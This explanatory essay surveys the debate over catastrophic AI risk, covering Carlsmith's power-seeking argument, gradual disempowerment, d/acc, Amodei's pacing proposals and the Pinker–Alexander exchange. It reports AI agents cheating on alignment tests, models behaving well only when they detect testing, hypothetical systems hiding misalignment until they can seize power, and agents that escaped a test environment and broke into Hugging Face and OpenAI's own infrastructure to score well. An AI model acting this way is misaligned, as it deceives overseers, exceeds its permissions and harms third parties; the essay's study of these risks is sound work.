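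For each of the ten failures, the agents' top-ranked method beat the original model on the held-back test. The methods that the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20 percent. The comparison favored the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing the results and the humans couldn't. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts.

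Another of the study's tests may matter more for the future, since people would eventually need to align systems more capable than any they already trust. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent.

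These results are encouraging for faults that researchers already know how to measure. They are less informative about faults that nobody has thought of or that a system hides, because the agents would have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and warn that a system trying harder to avoid detection might manipulate the tests themselves. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of such severe misalignment.

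### Why power is useful for almost any goal

Suppose a company tells an AI system to increase profits. The system could do this better with more money and computing power, and it couldn't do it at all if someone shut it down. The same would be true if its task were to cure a disease or prove theorems. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones.

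Carlsmith argues that advanced AI differs from other hazards because a system that sought power would work against the people trying to stop it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that seeking power is the best strategy for agents with a wide range of goals. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to such proofs, including one that Soares co-wrote in 2015. Even a sound proof about ideal agents wouldn't settle how real systems behave. A system's goals might extend no further than its current task, or grabbing power might be too risky to be worthwhile. A delivery robot has a reason to avoid being hit by a car, because a collision would stop it from finishing its round, but a robot would have to be much more unusual to disable its owner's off switch.

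Researchers can test parts of this argument on existing systems. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as more specific claims, including that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. That knowledge would let a system behave well only while people were testing it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote with Bengio as chair, found that models had begun to distinguish tests from real use more often. This makes good test results less reassuring, although a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave worse outside it.

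### The pressure to go first

Making a system safer may take time and money or make the system less capable. Safety researchers call this the alignment tax. A company that makes its system safer may lose customers to one that doesn't, so even developers who take the danger seriously have a reason to skimp on safety. Carlsmith adds that developers vary widely in how careful they are, and that most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people other than the developers, including those not yet born.

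States have similar incentives. Chan and colleagues warn that a country might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Its rivals would then have a reason to threaten or attack it before it gained that decisive lead.

But companies also have strong reasons not to release dangerous products. They face lawsuits, regulation and public anger, and a catastrophe would harm their own staff too. Carlsmith thinks ordinary testing would catch many problems in advance, unless systems deceived their testers. He also notes that people have declined to pursue some tempting technologies, such as human cloning, and says that in 1950 he would have expected nuclear weapons to spread further than they have. These examples show that restraint is possible, but nobody was earning billions from human cloning when people rejected it.

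### Mistakes that people can't correct

Most engineering failures become apparent, but an AI system's misalignment might not. Carlsmith argues that a misaligned system could have good reason to behave well for a long time after its release, because an open grab for power would risk detection. It might seek power only when circumstances changed, for instance after other failures had thrown society into disorder. By then it might have made so many copies of itself that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet.

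Yudkowsky and Soares think that humanity has to align the first superintelligence on the first try. Engineers can practise on weaker systems, but those systems couldn't take over, so nobody can be sure that a method that works on them will also work on a system that could.

Carlsmith is less pessimistic. He thinks it plausible that AI failures would become more severe, from stealing money to seizing infrastructure, but that people would manage to contain them. Each failure could lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements. This is the strongest objection to the whole chain, and it is most convincing if AI improves gradually and its failures are visible. If AI research speeds up as Chan and colleagues fear, there may be little time between a failure that people can contain and one they can't.

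### Near-certainty and serious risk

Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of disaster because they think that very few of the goals training could produce would lead a superintelligence to keep people alive and well, and that nobody knows how to aim for those few. They think they can predict that it would defeat humanity without predicting how, just as a spectator can be sure that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without being able to name the moves. They conclude that governments should agree to ban the development of superintelligence worldwide.

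The small-target argument is weaker than it looks, because training doesn't produce random goals. Developers train models on human writing and reward them for answers that people approve of, and the resulting systems mostly do what users ask. Disaster is nearly certain only if the small errors that remain become fatal as systems grow more powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares believe they would, but no experiment has yet shown this, and perhaps none could do so safely.

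People can call a risk serious without settling how likely it is. The International AI Safety Report notes that experts disagree widely about the likelihood of a loss of control. Chan and colleagues list several reasons why their fears may not come true. For example, AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, and it might speed up safety research too. They still think the danger is great enough to prepare for. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of their paper, lists measures such as auditors inside AI companies, a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities, and the option to shut down dangerous experiments.

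Paul Christiano's warning in September 2026 is an example of this more moderate position. He had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. Now he warned that "most people could die" and announced that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit, as Chivers reported. His increased worry is notable because of his expertise, but it is still one person's judgement.

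### Multiplying the probabilities

Carlsmith tried to quantify the argument. He divided it into six claims about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all six claims are true.

| Claim | Probability, given the earlier claims | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that beat the best humans at important tasks, make plans and understand how to gain power | 65% | 65% |
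| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build safe ones than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

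Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent and called it "highly-unstable". With his most optimistic and most pessimistic estimates, it ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. In May 2022, he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

Anyone can redo the calculation with their own figures. By 2026 AI companies were already racing to build more capable systems that plan and act, so a reader might treat the first two claims as certain. With Carlsmith's other estimates unchanged, that reader would get almost 10 percent.

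Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps makes the final estimate too low. Yudkowsky calls this error the "multiple-stage fallacy". People rarely feel confident enough to give any single claim more than 90 percent, but six claims at 90 percent multiply to 53 percent, and twelve multiply to 28 percent. An author could therefore make almost any danger look small by dividing the argument into enough steps.

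People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier claims are true when they estimate the later ones. If safe systems have proved much harder to build than dangerous ones, the later failures are more likely too, and someone who still pictures the present world will underestimate them. If Carlsmith had given 80 percent each to the trillion-dollar damage and its growth into a permanent loss of power, the overall probability would have been nearly 13 percent. The conclusion could also come true without one of the steps, and Carlsmith says he would add a percentage point or two for this.

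Carlsmith responded to these problems in his report. He points out that some outcomes depend on many things happening, and that this can be easy to miss in an argument with fewer steps. When he reduced his own argument to three claims, he again got about 5 percent, although he admits that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

He also gives reasons why his estimate might be too high. The scenario feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and in his experience such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. Most of the people he discusses AI with are also unusually worried about it. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5 percent but calls that number "much too low".

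The multiple-stage fallacy could make an estimate like Carlsmith's too low, but pointing this out doesn't show that his is too low or provide a better one. The table is more useful for finding where two people disagree. An optimist who thinks alignment will be fairly easy and one who expects people to contain every failure may both arrive at 1 percent, but different evidence would change their minds.

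### Dangers that need no rebellious machine

Carlsmith's figure leaves out disasters in which AI systems do what their users want. Besides an AI takeover, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists several sources of such disasters, including highly destructive technologies and mechanisms that concentrate power.

The most direct danger is misuse. Making a biological weapon has usually required a team of experts, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that AI might let one motivated person do the same work. Andreessen replies that defenders can use AI too. That is a reasonable answer for cyberattacks, because AI can find and repair software flaws about as fast as it can exploit them. It is less convincing for disease. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give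 it to patients one at a time. However, an attacker still needs materials and laboratory skills, which a chatbot's advice doesn't automatically provide.

AI could also help a small group seize power. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to obey. A ruler who automated their jobs would need far less cooperation. Chan and colleagues also worry that people with secret access to the best systems might use them to manipulate important decision-makers. They note that these dangers would shrink if the technology spread quickly to others.

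Many techno-optimists share this fear of concentrated power, and it is one of their reasons for wanting open-source AI. But a model that anyone can download, while harder for a government to monopolise, is also easier for a terrorist to misuse. People who agree about both dangers may therefore still disagree about open-source AI, depending on which danger they think is worse.

Hinton's warnings have moved towards this political kind of danger. When he left Google in 2023, he spoke mostly about bad actors and the loss of human control. By 2025, according to Fortune (2026), he was also predicting that "rich people are going to use AI to replace workers", and blaming the economic system rather than the technology.

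People could also lose their influence without anybody trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they couldn't function without human work and participation. Companies need employees and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions would have less reason to care what people want. For instance, a government that collected most of its revenue from AI companies would depend less on its citizens and might find it easier to ignore them. Each replacement could look sensible at the time, since the AI would be cheaper or better than the person.

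Unlike a sudden takeover, this process would give people years to notice and object, and voters could use the power they still had to protect their position. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a rough comparison. Many of their governments pay little attention to their citizens, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one.

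## Views between the two and views that reject both

Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky both expect AI to change the world enormously, and soon. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that it will happen soon. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge. They use "normal technology" to describe present AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how people should treat it.

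### Why a new capability takes years to matter

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction depends on separating invention, application and diffusion. Invention produces a new capability, such as a language model. Application turns the capability into a product, such as a code editor that uses the model. Diffusion happens as people adopt the product and reorganise their work around it. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. If AI follows the same pattern, a company could double a model's abilities in a year without hospitals or banks changing much faster than before.

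AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous, and Narayanan and Kapoor see this delay as a form of protection. Their example is a tool that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it detected were ones doctors had already found. Hospitals learn from failures like this to test such products for a long time before trusting them.

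The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, disputes the claim that AI will diffuse slowly, the first of six claims it rejects in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. One reason for doubt is that a doctor can consult a chatbot today without waiting for the hospital to approve it. More importantly, some dangers don't require diffusion. A criminal can use AI without going through a procurement department, and an AI company can use its newest model for AI research the day it is ready.

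Narayanan and Kapoor accept the point about criminals and treat misuse as a separate problem. On automated research, they reply that better software can't remove external bottlenecks, such as the need to learn from use in the real world. But in a passage quoted in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they also concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning it builds better versions of itself. Few others in this dispute have said so clearly what development would count against their view.

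### Resilience before non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous capabilities to spread, so they want society to prepare for them. The alternative is non-proliferation, which would keep the capabilities in a few trusted hands through licences, limits on open models or similar controls.

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson challenged them on this point in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He accepted that AI was affecting jobs slowly but thought its risks were abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

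They argue that nuclear non-proliferation has worked, as far as it has, because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Even so, it has taken treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. AI has no equivalent of uranium. The main techniques are public, and they estimate that openly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. A government that wanted to hold back a capability for longer would need ever stronger powers over what companies release and what researchers publish. If the controls failed, perhaps because someone found a cheaper way to train models, the capability would reach a society that had done little to prepare.

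Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. When self-copying programs began to spread across the internet, software companies paid people who reported flaws, tested their products automatically and repaired them faster. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. For years anyone has been able to download tools that find software flaws on a scale no human can match, and defenders have benefited more than attackers because they have better access to their own systems. For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

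They also concede that the early internet was painful, with 15-year-olds able to bring down major websites, and that government action might have reduced the damage. They think AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They accept that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run, and that tests before release could give defenders time to prepare, but they still oppose relying on restriction as the main defence.

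This means Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with more worried people less than it first appears. If restriction gains only a few months, that time is still valuable if hospitals use it to fix their computers, but nearly worthless otherwise. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience requires many agencies to act competently together, which the American federal government is not known for doing.

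The computer security precedent, though, is a history of attacks that people survived and learned from. It supports relying on resilience against similar harms, but it can't show that society would recover from an engineered pandemic or an AI system that resisted correction.

### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to change the order in which technologies arrive. He published "My techno-optimism" in November 2023 as a response to Andreessen's manifesto, according to Fortune (2023). Buterin agrees that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm. But he worries that superintelligence could destroy humanity or permanently take away its power, and he doesn't trust the pursuit of profit to produce the right inventions first. His proposal, defensive acceleration (d/acc), is to develop protective technologies faster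 than those that can do harm, and to prefer ones that don't concentrate power.

Buterin's reason is partly political. Small communities can govern themselves where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, but where attack is easy, people live in constant danger until somebody strong enough offers protection and then rules them. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) applies this argument to both larger camps. He argues that accelerating everything would leave attackers with the advantage, while a central authority created for safety might itself become the danger. He also thinks a general slowdown would reward whoever cheated.

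He would speed up four groups of technologies: physical, biological, cyber and information defence. The biological group includes wastewater monitoring, air filters, pocket devices that detect a virus in a breath, and vaccines whose recipes anyone can use. For computers, he wants secure hardware and mathematical proofs that important software does what it should. To protect people from deception, he favours tools such as Community Notes, which lets social network users add corrections to misleading posts.

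Buterin describes an imaginary pandemic in 2042 to show how partial defences add up. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filtered indoor air halves this to 1.5. If 60 percent of infected people then got a warning from a pocket tester, stayed at home and infected nobody, the average would fall to 0.6 and the outbreak would die out without any government orders. The infection rates here are illustrative, but the 60 percent is Buterin's.

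One objection is that defence may lag behind attack, as vaccines lag behind a spreading virus. Air filters partly avoid this lag because they are already running when the attack begins and work against viruses that nobody has identified. But someone has to install them in buildings all over the world beforehand, and few people profit from preventing a pandemic. Buterin recognises this problem and has worked on new ways to fund projects that benefit everybody but have no obvious customers. People have also usually invented protections after living with a problem for years, as they did with smog, but they can't do that if the first occurrence is fatal.

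The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that superintelligence might arrive in about six years, so people can't rely on building all these defences first and must also slow the dangerous technology down. He proposed two measures in reply. The milder one is legal liability, which could fall on users, on the companies that supply AI, and even on the owners of computers that an AI system hijacked, so that everyone would have a reason to secure their equipment.

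If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that needed fresh digital signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military. Without all three signatures, every chip would stop. Nobody could exempt a favoured company or army, because the same signatures would authorise all the chips.

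This is a more serious plan for an emergency than most optimists have offered, but it fits poorly with the rest of d/acc, a movement that distrusts central authority. Any one of the three bodies could shut down the industry by refusing to sign. Chips made before the scheme began would also lack the component. Buterin calls both measures temporary, since a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years. The defences would have to be ready by then, and they would do little about gradual disempowerment, which involves no attack.

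### Building what one fears

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, shares the optimists' hopes more fully than most people who warn of catastrophe. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, a forecast that the free-speech group FIRE has quoted. His interest is partly personal, since he recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

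His emphasis shifted as the technology advanced. In "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether its institutions could handle it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In a passage that Lockwood reproduces, he also wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help.

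Amodei's policy proposals changed too. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures, because it thought stricter rules written too early would miss the real dangers. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* later argued that the dangers had become clear enough for rules like those for aircraft. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a model that failed. He wanted lighter regulation for AI's products, and suggested that drug regulators prepare to approve good treatments faster, which many techno-optimists would also support.

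In September 2026 he went further and called for companies to slow the improvement of AI itself. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he did so because AI was increasingly helping to build more advanced AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators continuous access, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He wasn't asking for a halt and expected progress to "still seem fast".

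The standard criticism is that Amodei builds the thing he fears. He answers that if careful companies stayed out, the world would lose AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. He also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, rather than on a roll of "grim cosmic dice". Anthropic therefore tries to start a "race to the top" by getting companies to compete on safety. For example, Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies often become more interested in the practice.

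Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's progress in safety encourages rivals to copy its safety practices, but its progress in capability encourages them to build faster. He thinks this is a poor trade-off because even the best current practices are badly inadequate, and he adds that a company could set an example while second in capability.

The recruitment story is reasonable evidence that good practices can spread, but not that they are good enough. Whether Anthropic has made the world safer depends on what its rivals would have done without it, which nobody can observe. The argument that others would build the technology anyway was easier to make when Anthropic was behind them. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that by September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI dominated progress in the field. Anthropic was also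 preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf notes that it was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. In calling for a slowdown, Amodei himself concedes that competing on safety hasn't been enough.

His plan also needs support from governments that don't want it. Alberto reports that President Trump responded with "whoever wins AI wins", while Beijing dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". If neither government changes its position, the companies could still admit evaluators, but they would be slowing down without assurance that others would too.

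### The charge that both camps exaggerate

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, rejects both sides of the argument between "boosters" and "doomers". In 2021 she and several colleagues, including Timnit Gebru, described language models as "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together according to learned probabilities without understanding what they mean. On this view, people who expect salvation from AI and people who expect extinction both mistakenly imagine a mind behind fluent text, then disagree about its intentions.

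Bender also criticises how journalists choose experts. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, she complained in Prospect about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", with reporters treating industry insiders as authorities and putting outside critics in a "sceptics box". Her complaint is partly fair, because knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on political power, biology or the collapse of societies. But AI developers have evidence that outsiders lack about how unreleased systems behave.

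The charge of exaggeration is strongest against loose talk of "artificial general intelligence". Prospect notes that developers often define it by tasks that they can measure and sell, leaving out much of what people mean by intelligence. The charge is weaker against warnings about what AI systems do, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which AI agents carried out whether or not they understood anything. Critics of both camps can accept this. The Prospect article lists disruption of essential internet services among the real dangers, along with job losses, disinformation, theft of creative work and the growing power of a few companies.

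Many of these critics add that talk of extinction distracts from such harms. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns in Prospect that rules designed for a "future fantasy" would neglect the technology we already have. An opinion article in Undark suggests that AI companies have a motive for warning about a hypothetical threat, since it costs them far less than dealing with the harm they already cause. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes a related complaint about money and influence, that people worried about extinction have been better at recruiting students and placing allies in government. It also quotes Bender, who says wealthy people prefer the subject because they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first".

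Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Different groups read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and then said how worried they were about various dangers. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about immediate harms. Participants in general worried much more about the immediate harms than about extinction.

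The sample was large, and the result is good evidence against the idea that worry about one danger automatically crowds out worry about another. But reading a few headlines isn't like living through months of coverage. The experiments also measured the public's stated worries, whereas much of the complaint is about newspaper space, research money and lawmakers' time, which are limited in a way that concern may not be. A parliament that spends a year on a superintelligence bill may have no time left for one on biased hiring software, even if voters care about both.

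This argument rests on a disagreement about how likely an uncontrollable AI is, which evidence about distraction can't settle. Someone who thinks it practically impossible will regard any money spent on preventing it as wasted, while someone who thinks it likely will regard spending only on present harms as reckless.

### Policies they could accept together

People who disagree about AI's long-term future may still agree about the next few years. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, researchers with opposing views looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, then helped Narayanan and Kapoor write a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Asterisk published the statement that November.

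The two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do virtually everything that top human experts can do, faster and more cheaply. Both also thought that if such a system arrived within a decade, the world would no longer be normal. The *AI 2027* team thought this would probably happen, while Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect it. Some of their shared forecasts were cautious, including that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029. That forecast already looked doubtful by September 2026, when Alberto treated it as a fact that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics.

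The two groups agreed on more policy than the quarrel between their followers would suggest. Both accepted that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They opposed giving current systems independent control of nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions. They wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine models during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. They wanted governments to hire people who understand AI and to watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They also agreed that the spread of useful AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders learn to use it.

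Buterin, Amodei and Bender did not sign the statement, but much of it fits their published views. Independent auditing is the easiest point of agreement. Amodei has proposed it, and Buterin dislikes secrecy in powerful institutions. Critics like Bender also want more oversight, though they would probably insist that auditors come from outside the industry and examine discrimination and labour conditions as well as catastrophic risks. Better protection for hospitals, power grids and laboratories should also appeal to all three, because it is useful against ordinary criminals even if superintelligence never arrives.

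They would find it much harder to agree on stopping a model's release or slowing the whole field. Amodei wants both powers available now. Buterin would keep a global pause in reserve for an emergency. Kapoor and Narayanan consider a restriction on release extraordinary when it is based on predicted harm and burdens companies for what criminals might do. A government could adopt the shared measures without settling this disagreement, and audit results would give both sides better evidence.

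Agreement hasn't guaranteed action, however. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws with Anthropic's support. But Kapoor and Narayanan observed in their 2026 reply to Thompson that the federal government had yet to take concrete steps even on auditing or on protection for safety researchers, which people on both sides of their dispute had already endorsed.

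## Does greater intelligence bring greater danger?

People who agree that outsiders should audit AI systems may still disagree about what the auditors should worry about. The answer depends largely on whether AI systems become more dangerous as they become more intelligent. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist known for his books on language and human progress, thinks that people who fear superintelligence misunderstand intelligence and wrongly assume that it brings a desire for power. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and helped write *AI 2027*, thinks Pinker has underrated AI for years. The two argued about the question in a series of public letters in autumn 2026.

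### From a book chapter to a challenge

Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018) uses long-run data on health, wealth and violence to argue that reason and science have improved human life. In a chapter on existential threats, he dismisses the fear of superintelligent AI and complains about a "drumbeat of doom". The forum post *A detailed critique of one section of Steven Pinker's* quotes part of his evidence, a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who expected our way of life to end within a century also agreed that "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love". The survey shows that people who hold one attitude tend to hold the other, but not that warnings make people give up.

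*A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019) defended the book by separating its data on progress from its passages on AI, which the response treated as a matter of opinion. That distinction is still useful, because Pinker could be entirely right about the past and wrong about AI.

In 2022 Pinker and Alexander took part in a long email discussion of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Pinker and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus were struck mostly by its blunders, while Alexander and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson were struck by its abilities. Douglas Hofstadter, another cognitive scientist, also paid more attention to the blunders, but he was terrified of what later models might do. Aaronson published an essay by Pinker on his own blog, along with his reply and Pinker's answer.

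Pinker was harsher in March 2023. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces a statement in which he called discussions of AI's existential threat "unmoored from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI" and several other fields. He described these discussions as chains of abstract reasoning that add one dubious assumption after another.

On September 20, 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Shapira lists the stakes as $5,000 against $1,000. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), in the magazine Quillette, and offered four arguments instead. Alexander answered on his blog on October 6. Pinker published a much longer reply on November 23, and on November 27 he discussed the subject with Michael Shermer in the podcast episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (2026).

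### One power or many mechanisms

Pinker argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. A chess program, for example, can beat the world champion but can't order lunch. He objects to treating intelligence as "a quantity of power" that rises from animals through dull and clever people to AI, and ends in an all-knowing superintelligence.

In people, though, mental abilities are correlated. Someone who does well on a vocabulary test will probably do well on puzzles too, and psychologists call the common factor g. Richard Hanania, a political writer who exchanged emails with Pinker on the subject, suggested that arguments over g had led people to imagine a single scale of intelligence that also covers other species and machines.

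Alexander thinks something like that scale exists. He cites studies that found a common factor in the abilities of rats, primates and birds, and says AI systems show the same pattern. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts, often without special training in those skills. He also cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores.

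For example, suppose researchers test many models on grammar and programming, and one factor accounts for 80 percent of the differences between models on each test. If nothing else links the tests, the two sets of scores will have a correlation of 0.8. A correlation of 0 would mean no linear relation between the scores, and a correlation of 1 would let researchers predict one score exactly from the other. At 0.8, a model's grammar score would be a good guide to its programming score.

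This is good evidence that AI abilities tend to rise together, but weaker evidence that a single power produces them. A company that trains a larger model on more data may improve dozens of separate mechanisms at once. Similarly, rich households tend to have both larger homes and better teeth, though these come from the separate work of builders and dentists. Even if Pinker is right about the mechanisms, Alexander can still be right about the trend, which is all his argument requires. He mainly argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that AI will at some point be more intelligent than we are.

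Alexander also argues that a word can be vague in close cases and perfectly clear in extreme ones. He borrows a joke to show this. *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 parody of a scholarly paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human. It claims that calling any machine "bigger" than a person would be naive because size has no single meaning. A snake is very long but only a few inches tall, and a bubble has a large surface and almost nothing inside. But a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person.

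The joke is a good answer to the claim that "more intelligent than a human" is meaningless, but it doesn't show that AI will become the cruise ship. Alexander accepts that present systems are better than people at many things and worse at others, but he expects even their weakest skills to pass ours eventually if progress continues. He also accepts that progress will level off somewhere, but sees no reason why it should stop just short of the human level. That is fair, although nobody knows how far above the human level it would stop. An AI system also doesn't have to beat people at everything to be dangerous. One that was very good at breaking into computers could do a lot of harm even if it was bad at writing poetry.

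According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, Pinker replied in November that intelligence is a mechanism, not an elixir. That is a strong answer to people who think enough intelligence could achieve anything, but Alexander's argument requires only systems that are significantly more capable than people.

### What thinking alone can discover

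Pinker's second argument is that knowledge of the world comes from observation and experiment, however clever the thinker is. A brilliant AI system couldn't deduce whether a new drug is safe. Somebody would have to give the drug to patients and wait. This need for experiments limits any intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues, who take the prospect of such an explosion seriously, also treat the need for experiments as a possible bottleneck.

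The limit matters less in some fields than in others. Mathematicians don't need laboratories, and a programmer can test an idea in seconds. AI systems can also learn from experiments that people have already published, or persuade people to carry out new ones. And a system could be dangerous with very incomplete knowledge, just as a swindler only has to know a little more than the victim. Pinker's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would be omniscient and to expect slower progress in biology than in software, but it is less reason to feel safe from cyberattacks.

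### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

Even a very intelligent system might be harmless if it had no reason to act against people. Pinker argues that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, but doesn't supply the end. Like Andreessen, he traces aggressive drives to evolution, which AI never went through. He thinks people who expect AI to seize power are imagining a machine with the instincts of an alpha male, and he has asked why nobody imagines a female machine.

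Supporters of the danger case agree that intelligence and goals are separate, and they worry partly because a brilliant system could have a terrible goal. As Singal explains in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, they have long argued that a machine could kill everyone without malice. Their usual example is the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paper clips. They expect AI systems to seek power as a means to other goals, so Pinker's point about instincts misses the central part of their argument.

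A stronger objection would be that seeking power isn't worth the trouble for most goals. If developers can give AI systems limited aims, greater intelligence might just make them better at their jobs. Much then depends on whether such systems will stay within the limits people set.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, they escaped from their test environment to search for solutions to the test problems and hints about how to do well. Singal adds that they also hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. The agents apparently did all this to do well on a test, without needing a drive to dominate. The episode therefore counts against the idea that AI will respect boundaries because it lacks such a drive. It is much weaker evidence that AI will try to rule people,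 because breaking rules to finish a task is very different from making a lasting bid for control.

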